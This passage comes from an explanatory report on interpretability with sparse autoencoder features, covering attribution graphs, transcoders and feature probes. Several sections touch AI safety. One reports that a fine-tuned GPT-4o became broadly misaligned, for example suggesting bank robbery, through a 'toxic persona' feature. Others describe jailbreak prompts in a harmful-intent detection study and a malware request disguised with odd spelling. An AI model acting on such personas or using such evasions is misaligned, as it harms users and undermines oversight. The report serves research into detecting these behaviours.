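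Their first theorem is that this dictionary is the only efficient one if the texts are varied enough to include every combination of K features at many different strengths. No well-behaved dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly while always using fewer than K active features, and one with fewer entries than this dictionary must use at least 2K of them for some texts. In this sense, the features are atoms. The proof shows that if another dictionary always uses fewer than 2K entries per text, each atom can be paired with a different entry in it, so it can't be smaller.

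Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The new word lets this person describe both with one word instead of two, but describing a tree with no sidewalk then requires another word, such as "nosidewalk".

| Scene | With "tree" and "sidewalk" | With "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" |
|---|---|---|
| Tree beside a sidewalk | 2 words | 1 word |
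| Tree alone | 1 word | 2 words |
| Sidewalk alone | 1 word | impossible |

The invented vocabulary is no smaller than the ordinary one, and it can't describe every scene. The more varied the scenes, the stronger the pressure to use the ordinary words.

Real dictionaries have fewer entries than there are atoms, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. It applies to a dictionary with m entries whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible and which uses the right K. Such a dictionary recovers atom i if

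p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where p_i is the share of texts in which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the dictionary recovers rarer atoms. A third theorem extends this to hierarchies, in which a general feature such as "pet" is active whenever "dog" or "cat" is.

The theory predicts that many features of a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one, and that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features that occur often in both. It also predicts that a large enough dictionary will contain both general features and their more specific versions, so a general feature lost to splitting should reappear as dictionaries grow.

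### Testing the predictions

Peng and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, typically for search. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 73% of the features for the Google model and 69% for the Nvidia model had a match in every larger dictionary. Features that fired more often were generally more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

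Across five sets of training texts, pairs of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their features. PCA directions for the same sets matched in at most 15% of cases and usually in about 1%, so similarity between the texts doesn't fully explain the overlap.

For the third prediction, the team looked for features that matched known hierarchies: the first letters of words, countries within continents, and the classification of species. On average, features at every level were easiest to find in the two largest dictionaries. Some general features disappeared and then returned as dictionary size increased. The best feature for words starting with "a" fired on 96% of words starting with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24% in one with 2,048 features, and 95% in the largest.

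Their explanation is that small dictionaries learn "molecules", which are blends of atoms. With room for only one feature about pets, a dictionary learns a blend that fires on all of them. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no single feature fires on all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. If this is right, feature absorption and many polysemantic features should disappear in large enough dictionaries.

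The number of active features must also suit the dictionary, because if it is too low, blends save space even in a large one. The team raised it from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew, and when the smaller ones also used 128, the temporary loss of the "a" feature disappeared. But 128 was too many for some purposes, and no one knows the right number for a real model. In the dictionary with 4,096 features for the Google model, using 128 reduced the share of features that persisted from 73% to 59%.

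The 70% result is also much better than the recovery principle guarantees. Suppose an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as common as the first. T(m) is then proportional to about 1/m, and the guarantee covers roughly the √(m/C) most common atoms. With 4,096 features, it covers about 64 atoms if C is 1, and fewer if C is larger. The experiments therefore support the general idea more than the specific formula.

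### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from different ways of counting. Peng and colleagues also retrained some dictionaries for the Google model with new random seeds and found the same decline in overlap that worried Paulo and Belrose.

| Features | Matched with another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
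| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

From the smallest of these dictionaries to the largest, the share of features with a match in a dictionary trained from another seed fell from 92% to 54%, while the number of matched features grew 38-fold. Paulo and Belrose emphasise the falling share and conclude that dictionaries diverge with scale, whereas the atomic theory emphasises the growing number. Both sides find that common features tend to reappear and rare ones often don't, and both can accept that small dictionaries are incomplete.

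According to the atomic theory, the features that fail to match are mostly blends or rare atoms that a larger dictionary would sort out. The crowded planes that Gerasimov and colleagues describe would be an exception, because any three directions in a plane can cancel out, which breaks the theory's condition that atoms be well-behaved. If language models contain many such regions, larger dictionaries won't settle which features describe them.

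Combinations such as "blue square" pose a similar problem. If a dictionary contains "blue", "square" and their exact sum, those three directions can cancel out, so the theorems' assumptions exclude it. Ordinary SAE training doesn't exclude such dictionaries, so the theorems don't show that a large dictionary will be free of the combinations that Leask and colleagues found.

The two sets of results also come from different kinds of model. Most of the instability results concern single-token activations inside a language model, which have to help predict the next word as well as represent the text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. Until someone does, we can't assume that the 70% figure holds for the dictionaries in the rest of this report.

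Researchers can check whether a particular feature reappears when a dictionary is trained with another seed, and use the result to choose features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. The new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, and far fewer of its features depended on the seed.

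## How do features explain a particular output?

An explanation of a particular output has to identify the features that caused it and trace how they did so. A list of the active features isn't enough, because hundreds can be active on a single token and many have little effect on the output.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, show that an active feature can be misleading. They asked GPT-2 small to name the recipient in 300 sentences where one person gives another an object, and it succeeded on 80% of them. One feature was, on average, about 56 times as active on the failures as on the successes. Its label mentions cryptographic keys, and it fired almost only when the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with that object, but on only 19 of the other 255.

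The feature's activity helped to predict the failures but didn't show what caused them. The model may have confused ordinary keys with encryption keys and lost track of the names, but when Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the feature, the number of correct answers among the 45 sentences fell from three to two. Several other features separated failures from successes almost as well, so much of the same information may have remained after the ablation.

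Qian and Scherrer found a similar gap in their translation study. In later layers, sparse features clearly distinguished closely related target languages at the last token of the prompt, but changing the activation vector there did not change the output language.

### Estimating a feature's effect

The most direct test is to ablate each active feature and see how the output changes. A prompt can have thousands of active features across its tokens and layers, so researchers usually estimate the effects first and ablate only the most promising candidates:

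1. Choose an output score, such as the model's score for one possible next token minus its score for another.
2. Run the model on the prompt and record each feature's activation.
3. Calculate the gradient of the output score for each feature, meaning how much the score would change per unit of activation. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all features.
4. Multiply each activation by its gradient to estimate how far the score would fall without the feature.
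5. Ablate the features with the largest estimates and measure the real change.

Suppose a model has read "At the café in Leeds, she ordered a" and prefers "coffee" to "tea". The output score m is the score for "coffee" minus the score for "tea". Three features are active, and the rest of the model combines them as follows:

m = 0.1 f₁ + 2 max(f₂ − 1, 0) − 0.4 f₃

| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Estimated drop in m | Real drop in m after ablation |
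|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, past-tense narration | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| f₂, cafés | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| f₃, Britain | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The narration feature is four times as active as the café feature but has less than half its effect. The Britain feature pushes the output towards "tea", so removing it raises the score.

The estimate for the café feature is twice the real effect because a gradient describes small changes and ablation is a large one. Once this activation falls below 1, lowering it further makes no difference. Integrated gradients, which takes more computation, averages the gradient at several points between the current activation and zero. Here the gradient is 2 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so the average is 1 and the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2, which is correct. The simple estimate can also be too low when a feature's effect has levelled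 off near its current activation, because the gradient there is close to zero even though removing the feature would have a large effect.

These errors are more serious on some tasks than others. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared the two estimates for whole attention heads and MLPs instead of features, using a score that is higher when the selected parts preserve more of the model's performance. On a test of subject-verb agreement, the simple estimate scored 1.21 and integrated gradients 1.25. On addition, the simple estimate scored 0.14 and integrated gradients 1.20, so it is important to confirm the result by ablation.

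### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such estimates to find both the features behind an output and the connections between them. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They also treated the reconstruction error at each place as part of the model, so the features and errors together reproduced the activations exactly.

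In one experiment, they used pairs of sentence openings such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The output score measured how much the model preferred "are" to "is". Instead of setting features to zero, they estimated what would happen if each feature took its value from the other sentence:

estimated change in m = (activation in the other sentence − activation in this sentence) × gradient

A feature with the same activation in both sentences gets an estimate of zero, however important it is for writing English. The method therefore picks out the features that handle singular and plural. Estimates from the simple gradient were accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, so the team used integrated gradients with ten points. They kept the features, errors and connections whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold, and called the result a circuit.

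To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

Here m_empty is the score when every part has its average value. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison gives features an advantage, because each error term is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. Removing the error terms of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also counted the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream as neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since challenged the conclusion using MLP neurons.

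The circuits still showed how the model might solve the task. In "The athlete that the managers like", the verb that follows has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some features detected whether the main subject was singular or plural. Others detected the start of the clause after the subject and helped move this singular or plural information to the clause's end. There, a last group of features promoted the right verb form. But this circuit, with 86 parts, had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it leaves out most of what the model does on these sentences.

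Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could sort them by gender instead of profession. The circuit behind its decisions had 67 features. For each feature, the researchers read the texts that activated it and the words it promoted. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession, such as one that promoted words associated with women. They ablated these 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

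| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After the ablation, the classifier's decisions predicted gender with accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had chosen the features without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses. They could not repeat the procedure with neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable. The ablation result is good evidence that the researchers interpreted the features' effects correctly, at least in a small model with an easily recognised bias.

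### Transcoders

A circuit of SAE features is incomplete at every MLP layer, because the SAEs describe the vectors before and after the MLP but not the computation in between. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the effect of one feature on another through these neurons can change with every prompt.

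A transcoder avoids this by imitating the whole MLP. It receives the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output y with a few active features:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

y ≈ W_dec a + b_dec

A transcoder's equations resemble those of an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing its own input. With transcoders in two layers, the direct connection between an early and a late feature has a fixed weight, the dot product of the early feature's decoder direction and the late feature's encoder weights. If the weight is 0.5 and the early feature has an activation of 4, it adds 2 to the late feature's weighted sum. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the transcoders in the original Gemma Scope did worse than its SAEs for the MLP output at all six layers tested. This may be because predicting the MLP's output from its input is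 harder than reproducing the output.

A model often keeps the same information in the residual stream for many layers, and separate transcoders may then learn a similar feature in each of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder instead. Each of its features reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ is

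ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ aℓ

where a₁ holds the activations of the features that read from layer 1, and W₁→ℓ holds the directions that they write to layer ℓ. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced it to features in the first layer. This makes the explanation shorter but can also hide real steps, since the separate transcoders had shown Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer.

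Ameisen and colleagues then replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test was demanding because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. On prompts from a narrower task, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Agreement figures are therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompts.

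### Attribution graphs

A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves to each token from each earlier one, and the factors that rescale the vectors. These corrections guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

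Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. An attribution graph shows these effects. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, called error nodes. An edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) adds up all the fixed routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through attention. The edges into a feature add up to its weighted sum before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces an answer back to one can go no further.

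Suppose a Texas feature receives 3 from a Dallas feature, 1 from a feature for the word "state" and 0.5 from an error node. Dallas provides two-thirds of the total of 4.5. If the Texas feature in turn provides half the input to a feature that promotes "Austin", Dallas's influence through this path is ⅔ × ½ = ⅓. To include paths of every length, Ameisen and colleagues put the shares, without their signs, in a matrix P and calculate

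P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. P² contains the paths with two steps, P³ those with three, and so on.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the team removes the nodes and edges that influence the output least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the graph's completeness score by about 20%. This score is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of the output's influence that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. If errors provide 10% of the input at each of three steps, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

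For one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while separate transcoders had 0.78 and 0.37. The open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These figures come from different models and prompts, but they show that outside researchers can produce fairly complete graphs for small models.

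### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

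The team read the texts and output words associated with the features in the graph and grouped features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Both paths led to a group that promotes "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that did not go through Texas, so both explanations can be true.

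The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the features in Claude itself. They clamped each group to a negative multiple of its normal activation:

- Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "Austin" groups but left the group that promotes capitals largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the group that promotes capitals but left Texas largely unchanged.
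- Suppressing the group that promotes capitals made the model continue with something other than a capital.

They then used a similar prompt about Oakland to find a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not lead to California's capital, so this is strong evidence that the model can combine a state with the request for its capital. The experiment doesn't show how much the Texas path contributes at normal strength compared with the shortcut. Some other swaps needed stronger activations, especially when the new place was not a US state.

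Changes in other features are weaker evidence than changes in the answer, because the intervention holds the MLP outputs fixed across a range of layers, which guarantees that direct effects within that range agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the model's output as the most important test. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust those choices to fit the results.

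Grouping features by hand makes the graphs readable, but it also adds human judgement. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Describing a general step, such as promoting that word, therefore requires combining several narrow features. Some groups also include polysemantic features, such as one in another graph's Michael Jordan group that fires more strongly on the word "synergy". Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could produce all the groups they needed, though *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes an automatic method to reduce the manual work.

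Features are also easier to mislabel than the Dallas graph suggests. For the sum 36 + 59, the team found one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit. They first thought that one feature detected sums ending in 5, because such sums came next in the example texts, but it was a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They noticed the error because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but no such complete test exists for a feature about Texas.

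### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". This suggests that the model identified possible rhymes before writing the line, rather than finding one only at the end.

When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at the line break, the probability of the final word changed. The same intervention had no effect at any other token they tried. The timing supports the claim that the model had chosen a possible ending in advance. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder misses some planned words.

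### How closely a graph matches the model

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, so they show what the method can reveal but not how well it would work on a prompt chosen by someone else. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku also had a higher normalised reconstruction error than the one for the 18-layer model (21.7% compared with 11.5%).

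Error nodes are one reason a graph can fail to explain an output. Claude refused a request for malware that researchers had disguised with strange spelling and capitals. They couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Claude has features that promote saying it can't answer, and recognising a name suppresses them. To explain why Claude answered a question about a familiar name, a researcher would have to include these inactive features, usually by comparing the prompt with one about an unknown name.

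A graph can also describe the wrong mechanism even when its errors are small. Suppose an MLP reacts only to the word "Dallas", but nearly every text with "Dallas" in the training data also mentions Texas. A transcoder feature that reacts to "Texas" would predict the MLP's output almost as well as one that reacts to "Dallas". The difference would appear only if someone removed one of the two words or changed one of the features.

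Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences with interventions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones, and the researchers present the graphs as hypotheses to test.

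In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether transcoders respond to small input changes in the same way as the MLPs they replace. For each input, they compared the transcoder's Jacobian, a table of how much each output entry changes with each input entry, with the MLP's. In Gemma 3 4B, most of the agreement came from transcoder features that closely matched a single neuron. The other features agreed less with the MLP and varied more between training runs.

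This is a serious problem for attribution graphs, because an edge is meant to show how a change in one feature affects another. A transcoder can predict the MLP's output well and still give the wrong edges. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that better reconstruction did not always preserve the model's predictions better. The test doesn't refute the Dallas result, which rests on interventions in Claude itself, but it makes a graph without such interventions less convincing.

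### When attention does the work

Freezing the attention patterns lets a graph show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show how the model found that name among all the other words. They report similar failures on multiple-choice questions, where the graph shows that the model copied the letter B but not how it recognised B as the right answer.

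Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing step. Before the final rescaling, the score with which the current token q attends to an earlier token k is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where W combines the query and key weights of one attention head, a unit of the attention layer with its own pattern. If we write both vectors as sums of SAE features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for constants and reconstruction errors:

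contribution of a pair = f_i × f_j × (d_iᵀ W d_j)

Here f_i is active on the current token and f_j on the earlier one. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The team also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph to find which scores to examine.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier step had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt because it followed "Aunt". When the researchers removed this mark from the information the heads used to choose which token to attend to, Claude suggested typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to change 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads take over when some stop attending to "Sally".

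For the multiple-choice question, Claude attended to option B because a "correct answer" feature was active on its text. Suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to another option shifted Claude's answer. But error nodes hid the steps that produced the feature, so the graph doesn't show how Claude knew the answer.

Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and others when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Claude to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

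The method also has drawbacks. With 200 active features on each token, one attention score involves 40,000 pairs of features. More attention to one token means less for the others, so a full explanation would include why a head didn't attend to the alternatives, and researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand. To keep track of the heads, Kamath and colleagues went back to SAEs on the residual stream, but this means that the effect of one feature on another through an MLP again depends on the prompt.

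Other researchers replace the attention layers as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Lorsa, which imitates an attention layer with sparsely active units meant to have simpler roles than ordinary heads. The paper's 2025 preprint combines Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovers the kind of circuit that repeats "Sally", although the model was too limited to show much else. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this type for Qwen3-1.7B that show which pairs of features make each attention unit attend to a particular token. Neuronpedia has also redrawn the Dallas graph with these units, which makes it easier to compare the new graphs with the old ones. The attention units need the same kind of intervention tests as the Texas features.

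Researchers can also change the language model to make its attention easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 retrained to attend to fewer tokens. Accounting for 90% of the attention behind an average edge in an attribution graph took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary GPT-2. However, the simpler graphs explain only the retrained model.

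## What do features offer that simpler methods do not?

Training a dictionary takes a lot of computation, and simpler methods can do some of the same jobs. A researcher can train a linear probe on labelled examples to detect mentions of coffee in a text, or simply ask a model to talk about coffee. Both methods require someone to choose the concept first. A dictionary is trained without that choice, so its features might reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for. The evidence so far favours using simpler methods to detect known concepts and using features to suggest new ones.

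### Detecting a concept one can name

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector x and converts it to a probability. An SAE probe does the same with the feature activations f:

linear probe: p = s(w · x + c)

SAE probe: p = s(v · f + c)

The function s maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and v is zero for all but a few features. The encoder computes f from x, so f can't contain information that x lacks. But if a few features already represent the concept, an SAE probe has less to learn, which might help when examples are scarce or some labels are wrong.

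In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared probes built on these features, called SAE probes, with five ordinary methods applied directly to the model's activations, including logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe.

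With so many dictionaries to choose from, some SAE probe will usually do well on the test data by luck. The team therefore selected the best method for each task using separate validation data, and only then measured its performance on the test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

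The team then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". On the scale where guessing gives 0.5, a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 after the team translated them into French. It did not fire on the French phrase. Some features in other dictionaries respond to the same concept in many languages, but this feature's label did not indicate that it was limited to English.

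An earlier Anthropic experiment had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they could also combine information from the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, promising results for SAEs disappeared throughout the project once the team found a strong baseline.

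### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for a practical task, detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. They made the task harder by including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. The final test used different collections of prompts, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

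A linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. No single feature could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the new kinds. The team had expected it to do better than the linear probe there, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs should have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

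Part of the problem was that the dictionary was missing information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations on similar prompts, but 0.048 lower on the new kinds. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the second gap to 0.039. Another possible reason is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few features. The same violent words can appear in a request for help with a crime and in a request to count the words.

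Features did help the team find faults in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team corrected such differences before the final comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison understates what the SAE contributed.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found faults this way. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a punctuation feature separated the two groups fairly well because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. But they could have found this without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe on other texts and looking at the tokens it responded to most.

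Another of their datasets labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and about a quarter of its labels disagreed with the majority vote of three language models. On these disputed sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did, perhaps because logistic regression had learned some of the labelling errors. Over all sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

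The DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after the harmful-intent study and similar results elsewhere, including the steering benchmark in which prompting beat features. It turned to comparing models before and after training, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

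### Finding a concept nobody had named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these negative results all come from tasks where the researcher supplies the concept, such as detection and steering. In other tasks, the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. Probes and prompts are less useful for these tasks because the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to specify.

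Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses, which Movva and others developed. Applied to news headlines, it has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on vectors that represent whole headlines.
2. Select the features whose activations best predict how many people clicked.
3. Have a language model label those features.

Each label becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protests attract more clicks. This approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or using older methods based on topics and short word sequences. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

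Unreliable features do less harm in this kind of work because researchers can test the ideas they suggest without using the features again. If a feature suggests that protests might matter, a researcher can mark which headlines are about protests and check directly whether they attracted more clicks. A living-room feature that does not respond to French text is a poor detector, but it could still draw a researcher's attention to living rooms.

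Peng and colleagues list other such discoveries made with features. One is that the larger of two versions of the OLMo 2 model was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Another is that, in some of the data developers use to train chatbots on human preferences, people tended to prefer toxic responses and to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability.

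The distinction is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that SAEs beat simpler methods at discovery. An ordinary probe could also reveal the dataset faults that Kantamneni and colleagues hadn't known about. A dictionary has the advantage of offering many separate candidates, whereas a probe combines everything that distinguishes two groups into one direction. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important. Monitoring a chatbot for harmful requests, for example, means detecting a concept one can already name.

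### A persona behind bad advice

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used features to investigate emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and others had discovered it by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the OpenAI paper, reports that training on incorrect advice had the same effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car maintenance advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank.

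To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a dictionary of 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, to compare the model's activations on the same 44 prompts before and after the bad training. They picked 1,000 features whose average activation had risen, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

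The strongest of the ten features fired mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a role. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm. The team suggests that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training it on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

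Steering in both directions supported this explanation. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the badly trained models. The team limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, which makes it less likely that steering had merely damaged the model. They chose the ten features for their steering effects, so some may have been selected partly by chance, but these features worked in several separately trained models.

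The features had different effects, which a single direction for "misaligned" would have hidden. The toxic persona feature led the model to recommend illegal acts more often but not to make more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce such errors.

Wang and colleagues also varied the proportion of bad training examples. When 5% were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the usual test still detected no misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Developers could therefore monitor a feature to detect misalignment before it is visible in the model's behaviour. But once the direction is known, a linear probe might work just as well.

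The case was also relatively easy because the team already knew what behaviour to look for and which prompts produced it, and the extra training was brief. As a harder test, they ranked features by how much they changed on the bad training data, without using the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, although someone would have had to read the list and recognise their importance. Features weren't needed for the repair either, since training the misaligned code model on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers.

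In 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* applied the same two-way steering test to versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

### An auditing game

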